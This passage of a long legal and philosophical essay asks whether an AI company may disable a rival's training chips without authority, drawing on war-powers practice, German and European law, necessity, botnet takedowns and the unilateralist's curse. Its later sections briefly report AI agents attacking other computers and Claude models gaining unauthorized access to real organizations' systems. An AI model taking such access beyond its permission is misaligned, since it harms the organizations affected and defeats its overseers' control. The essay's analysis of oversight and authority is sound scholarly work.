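The best defense of the doctrine is its history. President Washington ordered attacks on the Wabash Indians in 1790 without a declaration of war, and by 1995 the Office of Legal Counsel had counted at least 125 occasions on which presidents acted without express authorization. Congress usually knew about these operations, and it paid for the forces that carried them out. In 1800 the Supreme Court distinguished full wars from "imperfect" ones, which are confined to particular places, people and things. The Court has since given considerable weight to settled practice between presidents and Congress.

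Acquiescence of this kind can be a source of authority, but companies have no two-century history of disabling one another's chips while a legislature knew and continued to fund them. A company that prepared its first shutdown in secret couldn't claim that anyone had accepted it.

Past practice is a less stable guide than the number of precedents suggests. In a 1948 memorandum, the Justice Department accepted that President Truman could send troops to Palestine to protect American lives and property, but warned that doing more without Congress would go "considerably beyond existing precedents". Two years later, Truman sent forces to defend South Korea without a congressional vote. Secretary of State Dean Acheson justified this partly by citing a list of 85 earlier operations. The list came from a 1941 debate, and its compiler had described the purposes of those operations more narrowly than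 Acheson did.

Truman's advisers considered asking Congress for a resolution on Korea. Congressional leaders allied with Truman advised against it, because asking might weaken his claim that he did not need one. Later lawyers relied on the silence that followed as part of historical practice.

Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, argues in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that only politics restrains presidents in using force. He knows of no episode in which the office used its test to deny a president that authority. This supports his view but doesn't settle it, because lawyers may have talked presidents out of operations in private. As Just Security points out, the office's opinions tend to record its approvals rather than its refusals.

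That habit helps explain why the limit moves. The opinions weigh factors without setting a point beyond which an operation must be refused, so each approval makes a slightly larger operation seem normal. Private refusals leave no precedent against it, and a president's lawyer can then choose among the approvals. In Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack*, a lawyer who had worked on the Obama administration's defense of the Libya strikes conceded that this use of precedent can be "a rigged game".

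Anderson thinks calling the law irrelevant goes too far. Established legal views make some operations politically easier than others. When the United States struck three Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, the narrow targets helped keep the operation relatively uncontroversial. The larger campaign of 2026 left the president more isolated, and Britain reportedly refused to let its bases be used because it thought the operation was probably illegal.

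Congress later objected. The House voted 215 to 208 to direct the president to withdraw from the fighting (Al-Monitor, *House passes Iran war powers resolution in rebuke to Trump*, 2026), and the Senate voted 50 to 48 in June (The Week, *Trump vs Congress*, 2026). But this form of resolution lacks the force of law. In November, Anderson noted in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026) that the war was continuing and that the newly elected Congress would still lack the votes to override a veto. If a president begins an operation on the ground that it is too small to need a vote, stopping it can take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

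### Essential decisions in German law

Germany's *essentiality doctrine* divides decisions between parliament and the administration by importance. Since the nineteenth century, German officials have needed a statute to interfere with freedom or property. In the 1970s the Federal Constitutional Court added that parliament must make the essential decisions itself and may not leave them to officials by passing a vague law. Whether a decision is essential depends mainly on its importance for the exercise of fundamental rights. The more seriously a measure affects those rights, the more specific the statute must be.

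In 1977, for example, the court considered sex education in Hamburg's schools. It ruled that education officials, as part of their public job of running schools, could arrange lessons on biological facts without a specific decision by the legislature. Lessons on sexual values and conduct affected the rights of parents and children more, so the legislature had to decide whether to introduce them.

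In a case from the following year, a neighbor challenged a company's license to build a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar, which some people feared could cause a catastrophe. The Constitutional Court held that whether to allow nuclear power at all was an essential decision that only parliament could make, because of its far-reaching effects on citizens and their way of life. But parliament had already made that decision in the Atomic Energy Act, and did not need to pass another law for the new type of reactor.

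The Act required precautions that matched the current state of science and technology, without listing them. The court accepted this open wording because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology and might protect people less well. A law on dangerous training runs would probably need some open wording for the same reason. Despite its own open wording, the Act named the authorities that could issue or withdraw a license.

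German law also gives police and regulators general powers to deal with dangers that no specific provision covers. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, in 2020, the states used one such power to close shops and restaurants, a broad clause of the Infection Protection Act that allowed "necessary" protective measures. As the closures continued, some courts doubted that such a general clause could authorize such serious restrictions for long. In November 2020 parliament added a list of permitted measures to the act, with conditions for using them.

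This strongly supports the scaling premise. It also suggests that under German law, a public authority with evidence of a concrete danger might be able to suspend one training run for a few days under a general clause, while standing control over who may use AI chips would be an essential decision for parliament. But the general clause empowers only public authorities, so a rival laboratory could not use it to order even the brief suspension.

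Critics complain that "essential" is vague, and that a decision is essential whenever the Constitutional Court considers it so. This is a fair objection to the doctrine's precision, but the court is judging another body's act, so it has less reason to call a grave measure minor.

Germany also adjusts the required authority to the size of an operation, without letting the government decide when one is too small to need consent. Under a separate rule announced by the Constitutional Court in 1994, the government needs the Bundestag's consent for armed deployments abroad. A 2005 statute provides a simpler procedure for deployments of low intensity and scope. The government's request counts as approved unless a parliamentary group or five percent of the members ask for a full debate within seven days. In an emergency the government may act first, but must then bring the matter to the Bundestag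 without delay.

In February 2011, shortly before the American air campaign in Libya began, German military aircraft evacuated 132 people from the Libyan desert without the Bundestag's prior consent. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the consent requirement covers armed deployments whether or not they resemble war. The emergency justified acting first, and because the operation had ended before the Bundestag could consider it, the government had to report on it but did not need approval afterwards. The rule therefore required much less of the government for a small, urgent act, but the court held that judges may fully review a government's claim that there was an emergency.

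### More precise law for deeper surveillance

The European Court of Human Rights requires a state to have a legal basis for any interference with private life, and the more serious the interference, the more precise the law must be.

Telephone tapping is near the top of this scale. In *Kruslin v. France* (1990), the court held that tapping is so serious an interference that the law behind it must be "particularly precise". In later cases it developed a list of points that the law on interception must cover:

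- the offenses that can justify it;
- the people it may target;
- how long it may last;
- how officials examine, use and store the material;
- what precautions they take when sharing it;
- when they must erase it.

*Uzun v. Germany* (2010) concerned a milder method. German investigators suspected Bernhard Uzun and another man of carrying out bombings for a left-wing extremist group. The men had found and destroyed earlier tracking devices, so investigators hid a GPS receiver in the other man's car and followed its movements for about three months. Uzun argued that the statute was too vague because it allowed "special technical means" of surveillance without mentioning GPS.

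The court disagreed. It held that the strict rules for telephone tapping did not apply in full, because tracking a car in public places reveals less about a person's opinions and feelings than listening to conversations does. It found the statute clear enough, since the statute limited such methods to offenses of considerable gravity and criminal courts could exclude evidence from unlawful tracking. The court also welcomed a later German law that required a judge's order for observation lasting more than a month. The authority needed thus grew with the depth and length of the intrusion.

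A state can still fail to meet the lower standard. In *Ben Faiza v. France* (2018), French police put a GPS tracker on the car of a man they suspected of drug trafficking. They relied on a general provision that let investigating judges take whatever steps they found useful for discovering the truth. The court held that this provision was too vague even for tracking, and found a violation of the right to private life. The police were public officials investigating a serious crime with a fairly mild method, but they still lacked sufficient authority.

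### What these scales are worth to a company

These rules support the claim that a site shutdown needs a weaker grant of authority than a worldwide shutdown or standing control. This is useful for designing AI law because a legislature does not need to pass a new act for every two-week suspension.

These rules are much less helpful to a company that wants to act without any grant of authority. When an American military operation is too small to need Congress's approval, the president decides, using the constitutional power to command the armed forces. When a German measure is too minor to need a specific statute, an official may rely on a more general one. In both cases, the decision on a smaller act passes from one public body to another. In the earlier notation, *A*(*s*), the authority needed for an act of size *s*, falls as *s* falls but does not reach zero in any of these systems.

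American law has also dealt with small-scale private force. The constitutional clause that lets Congress declare war also lets it grant "letters of marque and reprisal", which historically licensed private ships to capture foreign vessels. A captain's raid was far smaller than a war, yet the captain still needed a license under a power that belonged to Congress.

The Neutrality Act of 1794 made it a crime to mount a private military expedition without a license. In 1806 prosecutors charged William S. Smith with helping to equip a ship in New York for an attempt to free Venezuela from Spain. Smith argued that the president had known of the plan and approved it. The judge ruled that this would not excuse him, because only Congress could take the country from peace to war. The jury acquitted Smith, but the Office of Legal Counsel cited the ruling in its 2018 opinion on Syria. These rules concern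 military force against foreign countries, so they don't settle whether a company may switch off chips at home, but they count against the idea that anyone may take an action too small to need the legislature's approval.

Private parties, unlike public bodies, may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so these scales can't establish whether a company needs a grant of authority for small acts. The company would have to find its permission in the rules for private conduct.

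A company's safety policy could loosen as the rules on drone targets did. If the policy allowed a two-week shutdown at one site, and the first one went well, the company's lawyers could cite it to defend a three-week shutdown, or one at two sites. They would not need to act in bad faith, since each step would be only a little larger than the last. A company's board could change its threshold at a single meeting, whereas the president's lawyers worked under a written test and a legislature that controlled funding. Even so, in less than eight years they went from justifying the launch of 105 missiles at three targets, at hours when the sites were expected to be empty, to justifying the seizure of a head of state.

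## The small-scale acts the law lets private parties take

Private parties ordinarily may not interfere with other people's property, however little harm they do. Steenberg Homes, a Wisconsin company, delivered a mobile home by hauling it across the field of a couple who had refused permission. The haul did no damage, but a jury awarded the couple one dollar in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, and the state's supreme court upheld the punitive award in 1997. Under the same rule, a company could hardly justify switching off someone else's data center just because the act is small.

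But the law does let people use or damage others' property without permission in a few situations. If the site shutdown resembles one of them, the low-floor premise could still be true.

### Necessity

Sylvester Ploof alleged that he was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children in November 1904 when a violent storm blew up. He said he tied his sloop to a dock on Henry Putnam's island, but Putnam's servant untied it, and the storm drove it ashore, destroying the boat and injuring the family. Putnam argued that these allegations gave no ground for a lawsuit even if true. In *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (Munson, 1908), Vermont's Supreme Court rejected that argument. It held that necessity can excuse what would otherwise be trespass, especially when lives are at stake, so Ploof had not needed Putnam's permission.

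One of the precedents Munson cited is closer to a shutdown. A ferry carrying 47 passengers to London met a storm, and one passenger threw another's casket overboard to lighten the boat. The court held that this was lawful. The passenger had sacrificed someone else's property to save everyone aboard, including its owner. The court added that if the ferryman had caused the danger by overloading the boat, the owner could recover the loss from him. By the same reasoning, a hospital that lost its booking system in a shutdown might have a claim against the developer whose run made the shutdown necessary.

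The person who acts may still have to pay for the damage. In 1905 a storm caught the steamship *Reynolds* at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. The crew could not safely leave, so they kept replacing the ropes as they frayed. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (O'Brien, 1910), a majority of Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the crew had acted prudently but that the ship's owner had to pay, because the crew had deliberately kept the ship tied to the dock, which saved the ship but damaged the dock. Two judges dissented because they thought a dock owner who does business with ships accepts the risk of storms.

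O'Brien distinguished this from a case in which the plaintiff's own property threatens others and somebody has to destroy it. That distinction would help a company that disabled truly dangerous chips, since it might owe compensation to the hospital but not to the developer.

Both cases concern *private necessity*, in which people protect themselves or a few others. A company that believed it was saving everyone would do better to plead *public necessity*. As fire spread through San Francisco in 1849, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, blew up a house to stop it. The owner sued over the goods lost inside. In 1853 California's Supreme Court held that Geary was not liable, and traced the right to destroy property in a fire to natural rights independent of government. The court accepted that a person facing the fire must use their own judgment, but said that person is liable if the destruction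 was unnecessary.

These cases support the low-floor premise, because the people in them needed no grant of authority. But the law excused them because there was an emergency, not because their acts were small. Blowing up a house is not a small act, and even tying up at Putnam's dock would have been a trespass if done for convenience on a calm day.

### Abating a nuisance

In law, a *nuisance* is something that seriously interferes with other people's use of their land, such as smoke or flooding from next door. The person affected may sometimes *abate* it, or end it without going to court. Neighbors do this when they cut back branches that hang over their boundary. Someone who needs to enter the other person's land usually has to give notice first, except in an emergency.

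In *Roberts v Rose* (1865), English judges said that someone who can end a nuisance in two ways must choose the less harmful one. But they may not choose a way that would wrong an innocent third party, even if the alternative does more harm to whoever caused the nuisance. This rule resembles the least restrictive means test in rights law, with extra protection for bystanders.

Courts keep the right to self-help narrow. In *Burton v Winters*, a neighbor's garage stood four and a half inches over the boundary. A court refused to order its removal, the landowner attacked it anyway, and a judge sent her to prison for defying an order to stop. The Court of Appeal upheld the sentence in 1993, saying that self-help is for emergencies or clear and simple cases, and that a person can't resort to it after a court has refused the same remedy.

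Cutting a neighbor's overhanging branch is the best example of an act the law permits partly because it is small, since the law doesn't require an emergency. But the landowner may cut only the part that has crossed the boundary, and a training run in someone else's data center usually hasn't crossed one.

Apart from simple cases like the branch, the law of necessity and the law of abatement impose roughly the same conditions:

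1. The danger is present.
2. There is no time to go to a court.
3. The act does no more harm than it reasonably has to.
4. Whoever acts must answer for it afterwards, by defending the act in court and often by paying for the damage.

Only the third has much to do with size, and courts vary in how strictly they apply it. O'Brien required "ordinary prudence and care" from the crew of the *Reynolds*, and did not expect them to try every experiment somebody might later suggest.

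### Court orders against hijacked computers

Technology companies already disable computer systems that belong to other people. Their usual targets are *botnets*, networks of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely. The infected machines get their instructions through particular internet addresses, often domain names, so a company that takes over those domains can cut off the instructions.

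Microsoft has used court orders against botnets since 2010, when it acted against one called Waledac. *DNS Abuse*, a set of slides from ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names, explains that defendants have a right to notice, but criminals who receive it can move the botnet and destroy evidence. Microsoft therefore asked for a temporary restraining order *ex parte*, meaning that the judge heard only Microsoft's side at first. It eventually took possession of 277 domains and cut 70,000 to 90,000 computers off from the botnet.

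Under the federal rules of procedure, a company that wants such an order must show that it faces immediate and irreparable harm and explain why the other side should not be notified. It normally has to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period. American law thus already has a procedure that lets a company interfere with somebody else's computers urgently and in secret for a short time, if a judge approves.

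Microsoft used the procedure again in June 2026, against two criminal tools that ran on the same infrastructure: Amadey, which breaks into computers, and StealC, which steals passwords from them. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) linked the pair to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May alone. The company sued five unnamed defendants and obtained a restraining order. It then sought a longer injunction directing the firms that manage the domains to act against them. Microsoft told the defendants how to respond and warned that they would lose by default if they did not.

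According to Cybersecurity Dive, the operation shut down more than 200 domains and IP addresses that the criminals had used to control infected machines. Microsoft worked with Europol, the European Union's police agency, and reported that it had freed more than 18,000 victims' computers. Microsoft has filed about 40 such cases since 2008.

Other companies have followed. In 2025 Google won an injunction against a botnet of more than ten million devices in *Google LLC v. Does 1–25*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Microsoft went to court in both Britain and the United States when a British firm turned out to be hosting a criminal service called RedVDS, Computer Weekly reported in *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*.

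These companies have a legal claim that a rival AI laboratory would probably lack. In the Amadey case, Microsoft alleged that the defendants had broken into computers and infringed its intellectual property, harming Microsoft and its customers.

### The No-IP seizure

A judge can approve a broad act. The service No-IP gives people a fixed internet name for a device whose numerical address keeps changing, such as a home security camera. In June 2014 Microsoft was pursuing two families of malicious software. eWeek's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* reports that Microsoft had found that 93 percent of the domains the malware used were on No-IP. Microsoft obtained an ex parte order that gave it control of 23 of No-IP's most popular domains.

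Microsoft was targeting only a small number of the names on those domains. But No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* reported that nearly 5 million names stopped working, which made 1.8 million customers' websites and devices unreachable. According to No-IP, Microsoft returned the domains after two days because it could not restore service to the innocent customers. Microsoft apologized, and the two companies settled.

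The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, called the order "99.6% overbroad" because Microsoft had disrupted nearly 5 million names to stop a botnet of 18,000 machines. It compared the seizure to taking over a shopping mall because one shop was a mafia front. No-IP also complained that Microsoft had gone to court instead of reporting the abuse to it first. The judge had not heard from No-IP, which could have explained how many people relied on the domains and perhaps offered to remove the criminals itself.

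This was Microsoft's tenth such operation, so inexperience doesn't explain the mistake. The company had a court order and a narrow aim, and it still cut off many people it had no complaint against. A laboratory disabling chips at a rival's site would probably know less about who depended on them than Microsoft knew about No-IP's users.

### Hacking back

Some victims of cybercrime would like to break into their attackers' machines without going to court, a practice called *hacking back*. The main American law against it is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang explain in *Cyber Offense* (2026) that the act prohibits both entering a computer without authorization and intentionally damaging one by sending it code or commands. It applies to well-meaning defenders as well as criminals. A defender can also face a civil lawsuit for harming an innocent third party, which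 is easy to do because attackers often work through other people's hijacked machines.

The amount of damage affects the punishment more than whether the act is lawful. Intentional damage is a crime even if slight, and it can become a felony if the losses reach $5,000 in a year or if it affects ten or more computers. Damage to almost any data center would pass those thresholds. Congress has given companies wide freedom to defend their own networks, but Raghavan and colleagues point out that this freedom stops at the network's edge, much as a neighbor's right to cut an overhanging branch stops at the property line.

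Congress has considered relaxing the ban through the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have let victims hack back for limited purposes. According to Lawfare, the 2019 version covered disrupting an attack on the victim's own network and monitoring the attacker's behavior. Stener reports in *Delegating Hacking Back* that Congress has twice declined to pass the proposal because of concerns about identifying the right attacker, foreign policy and legal immunity. Even if it had passed, the bill would not have authorized a laboratory to act against a rival that had never attacked it.

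Newer proposals give private hackers a bigger role but leave the decision to the government. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) describes a bill introduced in July that would let the president issue letters of marque to hackers to fight foreign cyberattacks, as Congress once did for private ships.

In August, President Trump went ahead with a program without waiting for Congress. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) directs the Justice and Homeland Security departments to recruit private companies for operations against foreign criminal groups. Officials must vet each company and approve each operation in writing before it begins. They may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract. If an operation hits an American's computer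 by mistake, the company must stop and report it. The program's directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

The program relies on an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for lawful investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) notes that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects private companies working for the government. In mid-October, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had still not settled how to pay or protect the companies. The government continues to do such work itself. In November, the Justice Department removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers, according to *Justice Department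 strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026).

The written approvals are the part of the program that matters most for the low-floor premise. The administration wanted to free private companies to act against criminals, whom hardly anyone wants to protect, but it still required a separate approval for every operation, however small. The approval can come from two officials, which is a much lighter requirement than an act of Congress, but the company can't act without it.

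### Which conditions a site shutdown could meet

Ploof and Geary faced a storm and a fire they could see, while a company worried about a training run would usually be relying on a prediction. Pennsylvania's supreme court has considered whether a predicted catastrophe can justify damaging hardware. In 1980 eight peace activists entered a General Electric plant in the state and hammered on the nose cones of nuclear missiles. They wanted to argue at trial that the danger of nuclear war justified the damage, but the court ruled in 1985 that they could not. In a companion case about a nuclear power plant, it required the harm to be clear and imminent, not debatable or speculative.

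The company would have a better case than the activists in one respect, because disabling the chips would stop the run, whereas damaging a few nose cones could not have prevented a nuclear war. But the harm would be debatable because experts disagree about the run. The danger would be present if an AI system at the site were already attacking other computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A run that might produce a dangerous model next month would probably not qualify.

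The company would also struggle to show that it had no time to go to court. It couldn't say that a lawsuit would give its plan away, since judges already hear botnet cases in secret. It could also have prepared the legal papers in the time it took to prepare a way of disabling the chips. The more likely obstacle is that a judge would find it had no claim against the developer. That wouldn't show a lack of time, and *Burton v Winters* suggests that someone who has been refused a court order may not then take the same action without one. The condition is easier to meet if the danger is only hours away, or if the data center is in a country whose courts would not give a foreign company a hearing.

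The site shutdown could meet the condition of minimal harm if few outsiders used the site and the chips restarted automatically after a fixed time. If a hospital relied on the site, whether the shutdown met the condition would depend on the doctrine applied. The rule in *Roberts v Rose* forbids a method that wrongs an innocent third party, while private necessity allows some harm to innocent people if the person responsible pays for it. Under either doctrine, the company would need to know who used the site before it acted. Microsoft had not adequately established who No-IP's users were before it acted there.

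Of these conditions, the company has the most control over answering for the act afterwards. It could announce at once what it had done, keep its evidence for a court and set aside money for everyone it had harmed. At a site like Colossus 1, the lost rent alone could run to hundreds of millions of dollars. The company would owe the hospital compensation whether or not the danger was real. It would also owe the developer, though O'Brien's distinction might spare it that payment if the danger was real.

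Payment would not rule out criminal charges. Necessity is a well-established defense in lawsuits over damaged property, but in 2001 the U.S. Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may accept it in criminal cases when the statute doesn't provide for it. The company's staff could therefore meet all four conditions and still go to prison under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

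## Who judges that the act is minimal, and who can check it

Every test of proportionality or necessity requires someone to decide how likely the danger is, what else would stop it, and whom the act would harm. John Geary decided on his own to blow up a house in San Francisco during a fire, but the owner could then ask a court whether that had been necessary. In a site shutdown, the company decides all three questions, and the developer can dispute its answers only after the developer's chips have stopped.

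In the invented calculation used earlier, the chance of extinction had to be between one in 8 million and about one in 6,400 for the tests to allow the site shutdown but not standing control. If a company raised its estimate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the tests would go from allowing only the shutdown to allowing standing control, and nobody outside the company could show that either estimate was wrong.

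Developers can misread warning signs even with full access to their own systems. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that in May, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic behind the July 2026 breach, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Developers this slow may need someone to watch them, but a rival usually sees less of a training run than the developer does, and watching is a much smaller power than switching off the chips.

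### A competitor as judge

London's College of Physicians fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practicing medicine without its license, and it kept half of such fines. When an English court considered the case in 1610, Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that nobody should be a judge in their own case. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same rule to a company that tests its own product, since the company gains by finding the product safe. A company that judges a rival's training run has a similar conflict of interest, because it gains by finding the run dangerous.

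Coke's rule applies to honest judges as well as corrupt ones, so nobody has to prove a bad motive before relying on it. The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development shows how hard that proof would be. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks his pacing proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

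Similar complaints came from the left and the right. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump was foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) included the charge that the laboratories wanted antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Rosenbacke and colleagues, by contrast, take the laboratories at their word and blame the way companies, investors and countries interact.

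The public evidence doesn't settle the motive for seeking a slower race. A company that is ahead would benefit from one, but a frightened company would ask for one too. Going ahead with the share sale suggests that Amodei's worry has limits, though a worried company might also raise money to keep a careful laboratory at the frontier.

A company that shuts down a rival's site restrains only the rival, whereas an agreed slowdown also restrains the company that proposes it. It is fair to ask whether the company shutting down the site would accept the same treatment on the same evidence. The incidents Anthropic found in its own records might have given a nervous competitor a reason to disable Anthropic's chips, and Anthropic would surely have wanted someone other than that competitor to decide.

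### The unilateralist's curse

Honest, unbiased companies would still halt AI projects too often if any one of them could act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one overestimates the benefits and goes ahead. The most optimistic estimate determines what happens, and the more countries there are, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

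Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and each of *n* agents has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table shows the result when each agent is wrong 5 percent of the time. The last column gives the error rate each agent would need to keep the overall chance of a wrongful act at 5 percent.

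| Agents able to act | Chance that at least one wrongly acts | Error rate needed to keep that chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.3% |

A lower bar for small acts lets more agents act. If only three governments could order a site shutdown, the chance of a wrongful one would be 14 percent. If seven companies could also act on their own judgment, the chance would rise to 40 percent, even if the companies were exactly as careful as the governments. Each agent would also judge many runs. With ten agents and five harmless runs, the chance that somebody wrongly stops at least one is 92 percent. Thibault, in *The Troublesome Ethics of Jus ad Vim*, similarly worries that a more permissive rule on limited force between states might encourage powerful states to intimidate others, and that smaller states "can also get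 the idea".

Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example of an act that looked small to the person who did it. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits sent from England to Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

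The numbers above probably overstate the danger in the case of AI companies, because the companies' errors would not be independent. The companies read the same research and hire from the same small group of people. If ten companies all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of them would act wrongly would be no higher than for a single company. But their agreement would then be poor evidence that they were right.

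The harm a mistake would do also matters. Bostrom and colleagues say that the unilateralist's curse is milder when others can undo the act, although undoing it wastes resources, and agents who disagree may waste more by repeatedly reversing each other's acts. A mistaken two-week shutdown in the company's own country might cost only money. This is an advantage of small acts, unless the data center is in a country that might retaliate.

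The company could also say that the developer is the one acting unilaterally. If ten laboratories could each start a dangerous run, the one that most underestimates the danger will start it. That is a good reason not to let each laboratory decide alone whether its own run is safe. But if any laboratory could stop any run, the most alarmed one would decide instead. When the danger is extinction, too many stoppages may well be better than too many runs. Someone still has to choose between those errors, and a vote or a regulator could do so without giving every laboratory a veto.

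### How an agent could correct for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which an agent who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Agents could apply the principle by sharing their evidence, or by each asking what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one of their mathematical examples, a lone agent should act whenever it estimates the act's value to be above zero, but with four agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the agents' errors.

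*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents who know they are fallible can adjust for it. To do so, they typically need some idea of how many others could act. Companies able to disable a rival's chips would probably keep that ability secret, so each would have to guess how many others had it.

Agents can also defer to the group without changing their minds, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would vote for the act. Following the law would usually rule out shutting down a data center in a country with working courts. National laws help less with international disputes, because the country that most favors an act may permit it.

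Parry's question of who should get a vote arises here too. If only those who can perform the act get a vote, anyone who decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means is left out. That would badly distort a vote on whether to halt AI development, because it would include laboratories that had prepared a way to disable chips but exclude those that had refused to. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act affects, but leave the question open.

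Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may not support their principle, since dissenters acting alone have often brought progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

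Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a much better model for a company that publishes its evidence than for one that disables chips. The leak let millions of people judge the Vietnam War for themselves, whereas a company that disables chips acts on its own judgment before anyone else has had a chance to judge.

### Pettit on unused power

Even if a company avoided all these mistakes and disabled chips only when it was right to, the philosopher Philip Pettit would object to its power. He defends a *republican* theory of freedom, named after an old tradition of political thought. On this theory, people lack freedom if they live under *domination*, which means that someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used.

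Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains the republican theory of freedom with a kind master who never interferes with his slave. The slave is still dominated, because he can do what he likes only as long as the master allows it. Interference without domination is also possible. If you give a friend the key to your alcohol cabinet and make the friend promise to return it only a day after you ask, the friend will sometimes stop you from having a drink, but on terms you set. Pettit thinks the person exposed to a power must control how its holder uses it. The holder's goodwill or moral principles are not enough, because the holder could change.

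A company could follow a strict safety policy for years and still resemble the kind master example, because every developer it could shut down would be training AI only as long as the company allowed it. Developers might avoid criticizing the company, or agree to partnerships they did not want, long before it shut anything down. The arrangement would be closer to the alcohol cabinet example if a developer had given the company a key to its data center, to use on conditions the developer had chosen.

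On Pettit's account, domination depends on how much power the company has, and a small act is poor evidence of that. A company that could disable one site once, and then lost the ability, might dominate others less than one that had never disabled anything but could do so tomorrow. The premise that the act is small concerns only the act, so it can be true even when the company has enormous unused power.

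The company can fairly reply that a developer able to endanger everyone without answering to anyone dominates everyone, and that disabling its chips would reduce that domination. Pettit's theory gives the developer no right to be left alone. But if the company ends up with unchecked power of its own, the public will depend on the company's goodwill instead of the developer's. Pettit's remedy for private power is a state that enforces the law and whose citizens share control of it equally.

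### Ripstein on being right and strong

Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher who applies Immanuel Kant's ideas to law and war, objects to settling disputes by strength. Thibault quotes his remark that being "both right and strong does not give you the right of the stronger". When a dispute is settled by force, the stronger party gets its way whether or not it is right.

If the company and the developer argue about a training run and the company then disables the chips, the company wins because it can disable them, whatever the quality of its evidence. A two-week shutdown settles the argument by force just as a permanent one would, so making the act smaller doesn't answer Ripstein's objection.

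The developer arguably relies on a kind of strength too, since the run continues only because the developer controls the chips, and it has not submitted the disagreement to a judge either. This is a reason to make both sides submit to one. Within a single country they usually can, so force is harder to excuse there than between states that recognize no common court. If no court would act and the system were already attacking people, a Kantian could treat the shutdown as defense against an attack, but a shutdown based on a disputed forecast is much further from defense.

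### Whether domination is everywhere

Pettit's definition of domination may cover too much. The electricity company that supplies a data center could cut its power, and a large enough crowd could break in and smash the chips. The political theorist Keith Dowding calls this the coalition problem: for any person, some group could always stop them from doing something. If that possibility is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated, and domination is hardly a special complaint against an AI company.

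Simpson develops the objection with the example of a slave and three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. Simpson argues that even if all three are kind and have no plan to join forces, the slave is still unfree by Pettit's standards, because only their goodwill protects him. The same would be true of a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, whose neighbors had all sincerely rejected caste prejudice. Pettit also wants citizens to be strong enough to resist their government, but citizens that strong could overpower any individual. Simpson concludes that freedom in Pettit's sense is impossible and that people have to rely partly on one another's virtue.

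*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) rejects Simpson's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes how republicans try to narrow the definition of domination. Pettit and Christian List hold that a group can dominate only if it is organized to act as one agent. Lovett also counts groups that could coordinate almost at once. For example, diners in an expensive restaurant can expect the staff and other customers to help them remove a homeless man who has come in to use the restroom. Students could drive a professor out of a classroom, but normally no student can expect the others to join in.

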